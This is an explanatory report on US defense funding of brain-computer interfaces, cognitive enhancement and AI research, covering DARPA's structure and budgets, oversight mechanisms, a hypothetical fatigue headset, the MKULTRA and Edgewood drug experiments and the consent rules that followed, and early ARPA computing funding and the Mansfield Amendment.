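# Defense funding of brain interfaces, cognitive enhancement and AI, and its lessons for governing military AI research

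## What defense agencies fund and who checks it

Since the 1950s, defense and intelligence agencies, especially in the United States, have funded research on mind-altering drugs, devices that connect the brain to machines, and artificial intelligence. Some of the money led to tools that civilians now use every day and implants that help paralyzed people, but some paid for experiments on people without their consent. Several kinds of oversight developed around this research, and governments that want to oversee military AI can look to them for evidence of what such oversight achieves.

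The largest funder is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. It accounted for half of all federal research and development spending in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

### Brain interfaces, enhancement and dual use

A brain-computer interface links the nervous system to a machine. It reads signals from the nervous system, sends signals to it, or does both. Some interfaces sit inside the skull. *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* (Tennison and Moreno, 2012) describes one called BrainGate, an array of tiny electrodes in the cortex. A paralyzed person could still use it to steer a computer cursor 1,000 days after surgery. Other interfaces sit on the head, such as an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which picks up the faint voltages that reach the scalp.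 A cap requires no surgery but gets a blurrier signal. To send signals to the brain, implanted electrodes can deliver small currents that carry touch information from a prosthetic limb, and a magnetic coil outside the head can strengthen or suppress activity in the tissue below it.

Cognitive enhancement is the use of drugs, stimulation or devices to raise a healthy person's alertness, memory, learning or attention. Methylphenidate is a treatment when a patient takes it to recover lost concentration, but an enhancement when a student with no diagnosis takes it before an exam. Tennison and Moreno note a dispute over whether it helps the student at all.

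"Dual-use research" can mean research that serves both civilian and military ends or research that can both help and harm, and people often confuse the two meanings. Brain-computer interfaces fit both. A decoder that moves a prosthetic arm might also steer a military vehicle, and a stimulator that restores a function might also suppress one. Whether military or civilian research leads varies by field. The internet began as a military project and spread to civilians, but Tennison and Moreno argue that in neuroscience, civilian research is ahead of military research. A rule that covered only Pentagon grants would therefore miss much of the relevant science.

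### How DARPA works

The best-known funder of this work is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA. The Pentagon created it in 1958, under the name ARPA, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. DARPA still says its mission is to "create and prevent technological surprise".

DARPA runs no laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) counted a little over 200 government employees at the agency. About 100 of them are program managers, who fund work at companies, universities, nonprofit organizations and federal laboratories. Program managers usually come from universities, companies or other parts of government and stay three to five years. About a quarter of them are replaced each year.

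In that time the manager thinks up a program, persuades the agency to back it, chooses the research teams and sets their milestones. Every program starts with eight questions, known as the Heilmeier Catechism, which DARPA's *Structured for innovation* presents as a way to decide whether a risk is worth taking. The head of the manager's office and the director of DARPA must agree to start or stop a project, but outside scientists don't have to. The manager can choose whether to have a proposal peer reviewed. By contrast, managers at the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science outside medicine, generally inherit existing programs, must convene review panels, and choose mostly by the panels' rankings.

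DARPA tells researchers what it wants through funding calls, which are published invitations to propose work. Its biology office issued one, *Biological Technologies* (2025), in October 2025. The call listed topics from wound care to AI models of biology, and excluded work that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of practice". Applicants sent a short abstract, and only those DARPA then invited could submit a full proposal. Reviewers judged proposals on scientific and technical merit, then on contribution to DARPA's mission, then on realistic cost and schedule, but no criterion covered effects on society.

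Programs last three to five years on average, and then the funding goes elsewhere. A military service or a company has to put a promising result into use, though a good program sometimes leads to a successor. An archived DARPA page, *Our Research*, warned that former managers "may no longer be available to answer questions about their work". Admirers praise the speed this turnover allows, but critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say that it erodes the agency's memory and that managers tend to recruit successors from their own circles. Brain research provides some support for the second complaint. The biology newsletter Codon compiled a list of programs for its *DARPA Neurotechnology* and found that eight managers had led most of them over 24 years.

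The Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories work differently. *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that Pentagon leaders first set out priorities and threats, and the laboratories then propose projects to address them. Senior officials review the proposals within the annual budget cycle, but no single Pentagon office fully controls what research the department funds. One reviewer, the under secretary for research and engineering, also oversees DARPA but cannot certify the services' budgets. GAO found that this limits the under secretary's power to align those budgets with department-wide priorities.

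### The research budget

The Pentagon sorts its spending on research, development, test and evaluation into eight categories, numbered 6.1 to 6.8. Basic research (6.1) is done to gain knowledge, with no specific product in mind, and applied research (6.2) is done to help meet a defined military need. Those two, with advanced technology development (6.3), make up what the Pentagon calls science and technology. Most of the remaining money goes to building, testing and upgrading particular systems. The figures below come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the budget exhibit that accompanied the fiscal 2027 request.

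| Category | FY2025 actual ($bn) | FY2026 total ($bn) | FY2027 request ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 6.2 Applied research | 6.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | 9.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 |
| 6.4 Component development and prototypes | 35.7 | 42.4 | 103.8 |
| 6.5 System development and demonstration | 23.9 | 36.5 | 48.3 |
| 6.6 Management support | 12.7 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
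| 6.7 Operational system development | 51.4 | 69.0 | 132.8 |
| 6.8 Software pilot programs | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Golden Dome missile-defense fund | under 0.1 | 21.1 | 17.5 |
| Total | 143.3 | 210.4 | 343.7 |

According to GAO, the Pentagon requested nearly $180 billion for fiscal 2026, including over $20 billion for science and technology. The larger total in the table combines $144.9 billion from the regular budget with $65.5 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend from a separate 2025 law. The 2027 column is a request, and $124.9 billion of it depends on further legislation outside the regular budget. DARPA's share is small. Congress enacted $4.3 billion for the agency in fiscal 2026, and it requested $5.0 billion for 2027.

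Basic research shrinks across the table while the total more than doubles. But the small sums for basic research at the top matter a great deal to universities, which received nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research money in fiscal 2022. The Pentagon also supplied 46 percent of federal funding for university research in computer and information sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Researchers who take the money disagree about what "basic" means in practice.

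These accounts don't show how much money goes to AI or brain research, partly because the budget labels change. The Army had three budget lines with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their names, totaling $68 million in fiscal 2026, and all three are blank in the 2027 request. The exhibit does not show whether the work ended or moved. DARPA's "Biomedical Technology" line, $128 million in fiscal 2025, is also gone. Its projects moved to a new line called "Warfighting Performance". According to *Warfighting Performance*, a page on the federal budget tracking site HigherGov, the new line also covers biologically based materials.

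Secrecy hides more of the spending. Classified programs account for $58.7 billion of the 2027 research request, about one dollar in six. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reported that the Pentagon left classified projects out of its first attempt to list its AI projects. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) added that the list also omitted projects funded from operations and maintenance accounts, because the Pentagon could not yet track AI spending there. The Pentagon has since given the White House budget office a roadmap for capturing its AI investments, but the roadmap does not yet provide a count.

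Budget requests also combine AI with other spending. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists requests for $46 billion for AI infrastructure, largely computing capacity, and $53.6 billion for drones and defenses against them, including $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". It lists another $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details remain classified. Estimates of spending on "military AI research" can therefore vary widely depending on which of these items an analyst includes.

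Only partial counts of defense-funded brain research exist. Tennison and Moreno put DARPA's funding for cognitive neuroscience at about $240 million in fiscal 2011, with another $113 million across the Army, Navy and Air Force. Codon found at least 40 DARPA neurotechnology programs over 24 years ending in about 2023, and estimated that they made up roughly 3 percent of the agency's projects since 2010. Its two authors needed more than 50 hours to compile the list from scattered papers and web pages. DARPA told them that the information was not secret but that staff were too busy to keep the website current.

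### Four kinds of check

Four kinds of check apply to this research, and the people who run them ask different questions.

An ethics board checks whether research protects its subjects. In US law this is an institutional review board, which must approve a study on human subjects before it starts. The board weighs the risks to participants and examines how researchers will obtain consent, under rules that owe much to the exposure of secret drug experiments. Its review is deliberately narrow, and the regulations bar it from counting the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among the risks.

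Advisers on an ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) panel ask what society might object to. DARPA draws on experts in medicine, science, law and ethics to counsel its program managers, and in 2024 it piloted a one-year post for a visiting scholar. The first to hold it, law professor Rebecca Crootof, said in a Lawfare podcast that the questions are who will benefit, who could be harmed, who will feel threatened and who might want access. Such advisers can look much further ahead than an ethics board, but they usually cannot stop anything. They also have a lot to review, since DARPA starts about 50 programs a year, according to its *Introducing ELSI* (2024).

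Dual-use controls, such as export licenses, secrecy classifications and limits on publication, determine who may obtain the results. DARPA exempts its "fundamental research" awards from publication restrictions, export controls and citizenship requirements, and each award states whether the exemption applies. The agency does restrict information such as the performance of military systems and manufacturing methods critical to defense.

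A use restriction is a law or contract term that limits what people may do with the finished product, regardless of who paid for the research. In 2003 Congress placed a binding limit on the Pentagon's spending on Total Information Awareness, a DARPA program to search large databases for signs of terrorism. Congress also declared, in a nonbinding "sense of Congress" statement, that the program should not develop tools for spying on or policing Americans unless officials consulted Congress and followed principles that protect civil liberties.

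### An invented example: the fatigue headset

Suppose a university team builds a headset for people who fly military drones from a control room. Electrodes read EEG signals through the scalp, and software turns them into a fatigue score that both the operator and a supervisor can see. DARPA pays for four years of work, and the team tests the device on 60 serving operators. This example is hypothetical, but DARPA's 2025 biology call did seek work on fatigue and on "continuous or near-continuous monitoring of physiology".

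The ethics board reads the plan for that test. It asks whether an operator can refuse without a commander finding out, who will see the brain recordings, and what happens if a recording shows signs of epilepsy. These are serious protections for the 60 people in the trial. Once the trial ends and the Air Force issues the headset to every drone crew, no board reviews whether the crews may take it off, because they are now employees with new equipment. The board also never considered the people on the ground, because they were not research subjects. They could be harmed if the software scores an exhausted operator as alert and that operator misidentifies a target.

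An ELSI panel could foresee both problems. It might also warn that supervisors will lengthen shifts until the score turns red, or that trucking firms will want the headset for their drivers, and it might advise the team to show the score only to the operator. The program manager might agree, but then the manager's term could end, the program could close, and the contractor that takes over the design could restore the supervisor's screen because the customer asked for it. The panel would have no authority over the contractor, and it would no longer exist by then.

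Officials who apply dual-use controls would worry about a foreign air force copying the device. If the award counted as fundamental research, the team has already published its method and there is little left to withhold. If it did not, an export license may keep the finished headset out of foreign hands. Neither outcome protects an American operator whose supervisor misuses the score, because the controls allow the supervisor to have it. Secrecy could also make the operator worse off if it kept outside scientists from measuring how often the software is wrong.

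A use restriction in the purchase contract could allow control room supervisors to use the score only to relieve a tired operator, not to discipline operators or lengthen shifts. But the restriction would come too late for anyone hurt in the trial, would not bind a rival company that builds its own headset from the published paper, and would not make the score more accurate. Enforcing it would also require someone who can find out how supervisors behave in a secure building. The university could not do this because it has no access.

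The headset could lead to more deaths even if the volunteers consent freely, the score is accurate, no foreign power gets the design and every supervisor obeys the contract. If crews make fewer mistakes, commanders may schedule more missions, including deadly strikes that the Air Force would not otherwise have flown. An ELSI panel might have raised that prospect, but nobody would have had to act on it. The decision to build the headset belonged to a program manager and two superiors, who made it before the ethics board saw any forms.

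## Secret drug experiments and the consent rules that followed, 1950–1991

American research on interrogation drugs grew out of fear that the Soviet Union already had them. In 1947, after reports of Soviet success with "truth drugs", the Navy began testing scopolamine and mescaline on animals and people. The CIA started a project called BLUEBIRD in 1950 and renamed it ARTICHOKE the next year. Its officers tried hypnosis with sodium pentothal, a sedative, on people they questioned overseas. They also heard that the Soviet Union had tried to buy the world's supply of LSD. These details come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), the record of a joint hearing that reprints the findings of an earlier Senate inquiry, the Church Committee. Officials first wanted to know how a captured American might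 resist such drugs, but they soon wanted to use them to get information from people "whether willing or not".

### MKULTRA

The CIA's main program, MKULTRA, began on April 13, 1953, when the agency's director, Allen Dulles, approved a proposal by Richard Helms, a senior official in the clandestine service. Helms wanted a drug that officers could use to discredit people, draw out information or plant suggestions by causing a temporary, predictable mental disturbance. Under his proposal, the CIA's technical division would spend six percent of its research budget without formal contracts, because contracts might have revealed the government's interest.

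At the 1977 hearing, CIA director Stansfield Turner counted 149 subprojects in the surviving files. Fifty-six of them dealt with behavioral drugs or alcohol. Of those 56, 17 probably involved no human tests, 14 definitely used volunteers, 19 probably used volunteers, and six gave drugs to people without their knowledge. The CIA could not rule out that some of the 19 had also drugged people without their knowledge. Among the other subprojects, 23 studied motivation, defectors, and ways to assess and train people; eight studied hypnosis; and four studied magicians' techniques, such as how to slip someone a drug unnoticed.

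The files listed 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions. Turner's breakdown accounts for 74 of the 80: 44 colleges or universities, 15 research foundations and companies, 12 hospitals and clinics, and three prisons. The true totals may be higher. Most of the papers were vouchers and approvals for payment, and they contained little about how many people took drugs or what happened to them afterward.

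Some subjects had nominally agreed to take part. At a federal prison for drug addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, government researchers gave hallucinogens to inmates who had signed a general consent form, and rewarded them with the drug they were addicted to. The Harvard Gazette article *Life-changing brain tech, but with a chilling caveat*, about a paper by the ethics fellow Lukas Meier, describes more brutal experiments, in which some subjects heard looped recordings during drug-induced sleep and others received strong electric shocks several times a day for weeks. Some of them lost the ability to walk or eat without help.

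In the last phase, agents of the Bureau of Narcotics tested LSD for the CIA on people who had not consented. An agent might meet a stranger in a bar, invite the person to a CIA apartment in New York or San Francisco, and put the drug in food or a drink, sometimes while a CIA officer watched through a one-way mirror. No doctor was present. Some people were ill for days, and at least one went to the hospital. The CIA's inspector general wrote in 1963 that the agents were not qualified observers and seldom saw their subjects after the first few hours. So besides being unethical, the tests could not have produced much reliable knowledge about the drug.

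One subject was Frank Olson, a civilian expert on airborne germs who worked for the Army. On November 19, 1953, Sidney Gottlieb, who ran the CIA's chemical work, and his colleague Robert Lashbrook gave Olson and other Army researchers LSD in glasses of Cointreau, and revealed this about 20 minutes after the group had finished drinking. Olson became depressed and paranoid. The CIA took him to an allergist whose LSD research it was secretly funding. Early on November 28, Olson fell to his death from a tenth-floor hotel window. CIA director Allen Dulles sent the responsible officials critical letters, but his deputy added that the letters were "not reprimands". The CIA continued to give LSD to unsuspecting people for another decade.

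The practical results were poor. By 1957 CIA officers had used six drugs on 33 people in six operations. John Gittinger, a former CIA employee who worked on the program, testified that by the early 1960s he had concluded that brainwashing did not depend on exotic drugs, and that interrogators could produce the same changes through isolation, long stress and questioning.

### Foundations that hid the sponsor

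Helms expected qualified scientists to be "most reluctant" to sign agreements that tied them to this work, because it could ruin their reputations. So the CIA paid many of them through foundations that looked independent. Usually only a few key people at an institution knew who the sponsor was.

Gittinger described one of these foundations, the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, which paid for research in psychology, sociology and anthropology. One study was of refugees who had fled Hungary after its failed revolt, from whom the CIA hoped to learn about the personalities of Communists. Gittinger guessed that the society spent about $150,000 a year. He said it left researchers free to publish, and that many grantees never knew they had received CIA money and never did anything for the agency.

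If he was right, the CIA influenced research agendas by choosing which questions to fund, without needing to dictate the answers. His account is self-interested, though, and it omits that scientists who would have objected to working for an intelligence agency had no chance to refuse. Gittinger himself said the CIA closed the society partly because its staff had begun to see that it could compromise universities.

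The CIA used similar methods to pay for a building. It gave $375,000 to a private medical institution through an intermediary, so that the money looked like a private donation and qualified for an equal sum in federal matching funds. The agency's general counsel wrote an opinion that the arrangement was legal. The institution did not know the money came from the CIA.

### Edgewood Arsenal and the Army's interrogations

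The Army ran a larger and more conventional program at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland. About 7,000 volunteers took part in its chemical tests from 1955 to 1975, according to the Military Health System's *Edgewood Arsenal Chemical Agent Exposure Studies 1955* (2015). The Army tested nerve agents and their antidotes, hallucinogens, irritants and blistering agents to learn how well people functioned after exposure, which treatments helped and whether protective equipment worked. Some volunteers took only placebos or only tested equipment.

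A three-volume study published between 1982 and 1985 found no significant long-term health effects among the volunteers. This offers some reassurance, but the National Research Council notes that the Army did not ask for the study until 1980, up to 25 years after the exposures. The study also relied partly on questionnaires.

The Army gave LSD to more than 1,000 soldiers to find out whether it would disable troops. In 1958 it began another series of experiments, with 95 volunteers, to see whether the drug would help interrogators. In one of these, staff secretly gave volunteers LSD at a simulated party without telling them what the test was for.

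Army intelligence then used LSD in real interrogations. In 1961 a team in Europe gave it to ten people under a project called THIRD CHANCE, and in 1962 a team in Asia gave it to seven more under DERBY HAT. (The Church Committee's summary puts the total at 16.) None had volunteered. One was an American soldier who had confessed to stealing classified documents. His interrogators threatened to extend his drugged state indefinitely, "even to a permanent condition of insanity". A suspected spy in Asia became semicomatose, and the team was still questioning him more than 17 hours after his dose. In a 1963 draft rule restricting such interrogations, the Army called information obtained with these drugs "unreliable and invalid".

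### Why the 1953 consent memo failed

The Pentagon already had a policy that should have prevented much of this, set out in a memo that Defense Secretary Charles E. Wilson signed on February 26, 1953. The Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records 1944-1994* (1997) traces the debate that ended with this memo. Military doctors had argued about human experiments through the late 1940s, partly because planners of a nuclear-powered aircraft wanted to know how much radiation a crew could tolerate.

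Wilson took most of his rules from *The Nuremberg Code*, which American judges had set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors of murderous experiments on prisoners. Both sets of rules begin by stating that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential". Researchers had to explain the nature, duration, purpose and hazards of an experiment, and had to stop if it seemed likely to injure or kill the subject. Wilson also required subjects to consent in writing before a witness, and the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force to approve each experiment in writing.

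Wilson's memo, the Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953), was top secret. He addressed it to the three service secretaries, with copies to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a research board, and the Pentagon did not declassify it until August 1975. The Army did issue an implementing order, and officials discussed possible guidelines at Edgewood in March 1953, according to the National Academies' *Veterans at Risk* (1993), so ignorance of the rules cannot explain everything that happened there. But soldiers could not insist on protections they had no clearance to read about, and journalists and members of Congress could not ask whether the Army was providing them.

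The policy was also narrow, applying only to Pentagon research on defenses against atomic, biological and chemical weapons. It did not cover the CIA, which is not part of the Pentagon, and Dulles approved MKULTRA less than seven weeks after Wilson signed the policy. Army intelligence officers considered drugged interrogation a matter of national security. In their 1959 study of the idea, they accepted that the law set limits but argued that the stakes might allow "a more tolerant interpretation of moral-ethical values".

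Officials skipped steps even where the policy plainly applied. In April 1956, Army planners sent the secretary of the Army a proposal to test LSD on soldiers. The Church Committee found no evidence that he reviewed or approved it, but the Army's chief of staff authorized the tests within a month. The researchers who began the 1958 interrogation series treated his authorization as sufficient and did not seek the surgeon general's approval. During a briefing, a general orally approved the use of LSD in actual interrogations.

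The consent forms did not meet Wilson's standard either. They did not name LSD or describe its psychological risks, mentioning only "transitory discomfort". Volunteers also signed a secrecy statement that threatened military punishment if they revealed the intelligence center's involvement. A man with frightening aftereffects might therefore have been afraid to tell a doctor what had happened.

No independent board examined the forms. Wilson made each researcher personally responsible for the quality of consent and each service secretary responsible for compliance, so the people who wanted the results also enforced the rules. CIA managers similarly kept the agency's medical staff out of MKULTRA and did not ask its general counsel about the secret LSD tests, even though he had called the handling of Olson's case "culpable negligence". An inspector discovered the tests by chance in 1963, and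 the agency suspended them. Helms spent the next year asking to resume them, while admitting that "we have no answer to the moral issue", but his superiors never formally decided.

### Exposure

In January 1973, shortly before both men retired, Gottlieb destroyed the MKULTRA files on orders from Helms, by then the CIA's director. Helms later said he wanted to spare the program's outside helpers from embarrassment. When a White House commission and the Church Committee investigated in 1975, they had to rely heavily on the inspector general's 1963 report. They revealed the secret tests and how Olson had died but could not reconstruct the whole program.

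The writer John Marks then requested records under the Freedom of Information Act. In March 1977 Frank Laubinger, the CIA employee handling the request, found seven boxes that Gottlieb had missed because the budget staff had filed them separately. Senator Edward Kennedy said at the August hearing that Marks had "accomplished what two U.S. Senate committees could not". Turner gave the senators the names of the researchers and institutions but kept them classified. Many scientists still did not know whether they had worked for the CIA.

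### The rules that followed

Congress passed its main research ethics law, the National Research Act, in July 1974, before most of this became public. It was responding to the Tuskegee study, in which federal doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The act required ethics boards at institutions that sought grants from the Public Health Service, and it set up a national commission. In 1979 that commission published the Belmont Report, which bases research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In practice this means getting informed consent, weighing risks against benefits, and choosing fairly who bears the risks.

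The federal health department had issued rules in May 1974, which the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments later called "a watershed event". But the rules did not bind the Pentagon or the CIA. Kennedy sponsored bills to close this gap, and the Senate Subcommittee on Health and Scientific Research's *Human Drug Testing by the CIA, 1977* (1977) records hearings on one bill, which would have created a presidential commission to protect research subjects.

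Presidents restricted human experiments by the intelligence agencies sooner. In 1976 Gerald Ford prohibited the agencies from testing drugs on people without written, witnessed consent. Jimmy Carter's 1978 order made them follow the health department's rules in all research on human subjects, and Ronald Reagan kept that requirement in 1981.

A 1984 statute, 10 U.S.C. 980, bars the Defense Department from spending its funds on research with a human subject unless the subject gives informed consent in advance. If the research is meant to benefit the subject, a legal representative may consent instead. Since 2001 the defense secretary has been able to waive the requirement for a particular project to develop a medical product that the armed forces need, if the research may directly benefit the subject.

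In 1991 the Pentagon and more than a dozen other federal agencies adopted shared regulations known as the Common Rule. It requires ethics boards to keep reviewing a study after they approve it, and it lists what researchers must tell subjects. Unlike Wilson's policy, it is public and applies to research of every kind, not just work on a few classes of weapon.

The Pentagon adds its own requirements in Instruction 3216.02, which it reissued in 2020 and amended in 2022. Several address the pressures of military life. Superiors may not influence a subordinate's decision to join a study, and they may not attend the recruitment session. If researchers recruit troops as a group for a study with more than minimal risk, an independent ombudsman must attend that session. When an outside institution does the research, a Pentagon official must review it before work starts, even if the institution's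 own board has approved it. The instruction also bars research on detainees, with a narrow exception for experimental treatments that American troops could also receive.

These rules protect research subjects but, as with the fatigue headset, none of them controls what the Pentagon later does with the results. A revision of the Common Rule that took effect in 2018 also excludes "authorized operational activities" for defense and intelligence from its definition of research, and lets each agency decide which activities qualify. An agency that classed something like THIRD CHANCE as an operation would not need an ethics board's approval, although laws against abusing prisoners would still apply. Research rules also do not settle questions of consent when commanders give drugs to troops on missions.

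### United States v. Stanley

The new rules also did little for people the Army had already harmed. James Stanley, an Army sergeant, volunteered in 1958 for what he believed were tests of protective clothing and equipment. The Army secretly gave him LSD. He said he suffered hallucinations and memory loss, and sometimes woke at night and beat his wife and children without remembering it later. He learned about the LSD in 1975, when the Army wrote to ask him to join a follow-up study.

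Stanley sued, and in 1987 the Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4. Under a 1950 precedent, *Feres v. United States*, service members could not sue the government for injuries arising from their service. Stanley therefore tried to sue the responsible officials personally for violating his constitutional rights. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that courts should not allow such claims either, because they would draw judges into questions of military discipline and decision-making. The dissenters cited the Nuremberg Code, as the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* notes.

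Stanley lost his case because he was a soldier. Harold Blauer, a civilian patient, died in January 1953 after doctors at a New York psychiatric institute injected him with a mescaline derivative under an Army contract. A federal judge awarded Blauer's estate about $700,000 the year Stanley lost. Congress later passed a special law for Stanley, and arbitrators awarded him about $400,000 in 1996, but the law gave other soldiers no right to damages.

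Veterans could still ask a court to order the Army to act. *National Academy of Sciences Finds Gaps in Army's Study* (Stolz, 2018) reports that they eventually won an injunction requiring the Army to notify test subjects of possible long-term health effects, and that the Army published a review of the evidence in 2016. That was more than 40 years after the last Edgewood tests.

### Trust and the warning about brain implants

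CIA officials knew the program could lose them public trust, so they became more secretive. The inspector general warned in 1957 that disclosure would have "serious repercussions in political and diplomatic circles", and recommended concealing the work from the American public. At the 1977 hearing, Kennedy said that the experiments had violated that trust and that destroying the files had violated it again.

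The public's loss of trust is hard to measure because the Senate inquiries collected testimony and documents rather than surveys. Later distrust of military medicine also has other causes. Tennison and Moreno quote the political scientist Peter W. Singer, who doubts that the Pentagon's past reassures the first soldiers to face human enhancement. His examples, which do not include LSD, are atomic bomb tests, Agent Orange and Gulf War syndrome.

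The experiments have had a clearer influence on scholars who write about military brain research. Tennison, Moreno and Giordano, in *Security threats versus aggregated truths*, argue that security agencies value secrecy and speed while science depends on openness and slow testing, and that this conflict can lead to unethical experiments. The Army's LSD program is a good example. Its 1959 study recommended using the drug in interrogations, partly because it had found "not a single case of residual ill effect". Olson, who had worked for the Army, had died almost six years earlier, but the CIA had not told the Army's intelligence staff how he died.

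Meier applies this history to brain implants. He thinks MKULTRA failed to control minds largely because its methods were crude, and that better technology might remove that obstacle. He thinks experiments that reconstruct images from brain signals bring researchers close to getting information from unwilling people. He also cites a patient with Parkinson's disease who broke into a car when doctors switched on his brain stimulator and returned to normal when they switched it off.

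These examples show that the brain is open to interference, but not that anyone can control it. Meier told the Harvard Gazette that nobody could predict which stimulation would produce such behavior, let alone cause it at will. He supports further American work on brain interfaces, partly to keep the country ahead of its adversaries. Helms made a similar argument in 1964, when he cited Soviet advances in asking to resume the secret drug tests.

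## How defense money shaped early AI and brain-interface research, 1962–1993

The CIA used foundations to hide its funding of drug research, but ARPA funded computer science openly. Scholars still disagree about whether ARPA's money gave scientists unusual freedom or steered them toward problems the military wanted solved.

Private and military money both funded early AI research. The 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field ran on $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation, plus the salaries that companies paid their own staff, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The Air Force paid for most of the Logic Theorist, an early landmark program that proved theorems in formal logic. IBM sent researchers to Dartmouth, but around 1960 an internal IBM report argued against broad support for AI. ARPA therefore had few rivals when it began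 funding the field on a large scale in 1962.

### Licklider's computing office

In 1962 ARPA created its Information Processing Techniques Office and chose the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run it. In a 1960 paper he had described "man-computer symbiosis", in which a person and a machine would work through a problem together. Most computers then processed one job after another while users waited for printed results. ARPA wanted better command and control, the systems officers use to follow events and give orders. Licklider argued that AI was essential to such systems, but he interpreted the task broadly enough to fund research on theorem proving, language, graphics and pattern recognition.

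Most of the AI money went to MIT, Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon) and, from 1963, Stanford. The Stanford Research Institute, a contract laboratory tied to the university, became a fourth center in 1966. ARPA paid for teams over several years, so graduate students could count on support until they finished their degrees. Robert Taylor, who took over the office in 1966, could not remember ever funding an individual's work.

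Licklider's office did not use peer review and, as at DARPA today, a program manager usually had to persuade only two superiors. Taylor called this short chain of approval "the joy of ARPA". Each head of the office could choose his successor, which kept Licklider's vision in place through the 1960s. The Pentagon usually monitored research contracts closely against written specifications, but the National Research Council found that the office avoided this by hiring managers who knew the science. Nobody advised the office on social effects, since panels on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) did not appear until about 1990.

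The office defined its goals loosely, as its largest early grant shows. Project MAC at MIT received $25 million from 1963 to 1970, mainly to develop time-sharing, in which a computer switches among users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine. Licklider justified the project to the military as command-and-control research. He later said, "I wanted interactive computing, I wanted time-sharing." About a third of the project's $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, with few specific objectives.

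Much of what people now do with computers owes something to this work. Project MAC let people write and edit documents on a shared machine. Programmers at Bell Laboratories, frustrated by the complexity of the project's second system, wrote a simpler one called Unix. The Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a mobile robot that required new methods of planning and machine vision. ARPA also paid for the network that grew into the internet. The network's first signal passed between the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Stanford Research Institute on October 29, 1969, according to DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020).

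Young researchers who trained at the main centers usually could not get ARPA money to continue the same work elsewhere. The National Science Foundation supported individual scientists at many more universities but had little money for them. In 1967 its computing office spent $11.3 million of its $12.8 million budget on institutional support, chiefly university computing services. Computer scientists whose ideas did not appeal to ARPA's small group of managers had few other sources of large sums.

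### Campus protest and the Mansfield Amendment

During the Vietnam War, students and some faculty began to challenge military research at their universities. In April 1969, protesters at Stanford occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, which did classified work, for nine days. Stanford soon ended classified research on campus and cut its ties with the Stanford Research Institute, which became independent in 1970. Protesters at MIT targeted the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. In 1973, MIT spun it off as the independent Draper Laboratory.

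Weapons work continued after the separations. Both laboratories kept their military customers, and the universities gave up whatever control they had over the work. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which it had set up to study air defense. The AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford stayed on campus and continued to take ARPA money. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, published by Science for the People, an activist group that scientists founded in this period, acknowledges that military work left the universities only "for a time".

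In November 1969, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The ban was Section 203 of that year's defense authorization law, *Public Law 91-121* (1969), and became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senate Majority Leader Mike Mansfield. He said the Pentagon had spent $400 million in a year on research unrelated to its mission. Officials answered that the $400 million was the total for all their relatively basic research, much of which served current or possible military needs, as Physics Today reported.

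The Pentagon ordered a review of every active project but never defined "direct and apparent". GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reports that, according to officials, nearly any project could qualify if someone described it in the right phrases. Decisions varied as a result. Air Force reviewers rejected 88 astronomy projects, and a senior official reinstated 73 of them. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of diet and tooth decay, reasoning that most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit.

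Reviewers disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. Of those, 220 had fiscal 1970 funding, which totaled $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the Pentagon's basic research money that year. Most of the $8.8 million was for work that the services had already funded or were doing themselves, and they canceled only $2.2 million in planned spending. The long-term loss was larger, because many of these projects had received money for a decade or more and would probably have received it again. A few fields suffered badly, including nuclear physics, where the Air Force disqualified 26 of its 27 projects.

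ARPA disqualified none of its projects. It approved about 400, including "Voluntary Enhancement of Physiological Functions" and a $9.6 million effort to build computer tools for behavioral scientists. GAO questioned whether several of the projects met the amendment's test. ARPA's director told Congress that he had already pushed the agency toward military needs in 1967 and 1968, and that the amendment mainly forced it to document each project's relevance.

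Budget cuts also make the amendment's effect hard to isolate. An Air Force official told Physics Today (*Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, July 1970) that his service was reducing research because it had less money, and that it used section 203 mainly to decide which programs to cut. Meanwhile, a House committee that wanted to repeal section 203 was considering a different restriction, which would deny defense research money to universities where protesters disrupted debate.

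Congress weakened the test in October 1970. A project now needed only a "potential relationship to a military function or operation", and the secretary of defense decided whether it had one. *Public Law 91-441* (U.S. Congress, 1970) applied the same wording to research that contractors chose themselves and charged to the Pentagon. The weaker test for research projects later became part of the permanent legal code, as Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016) shows.

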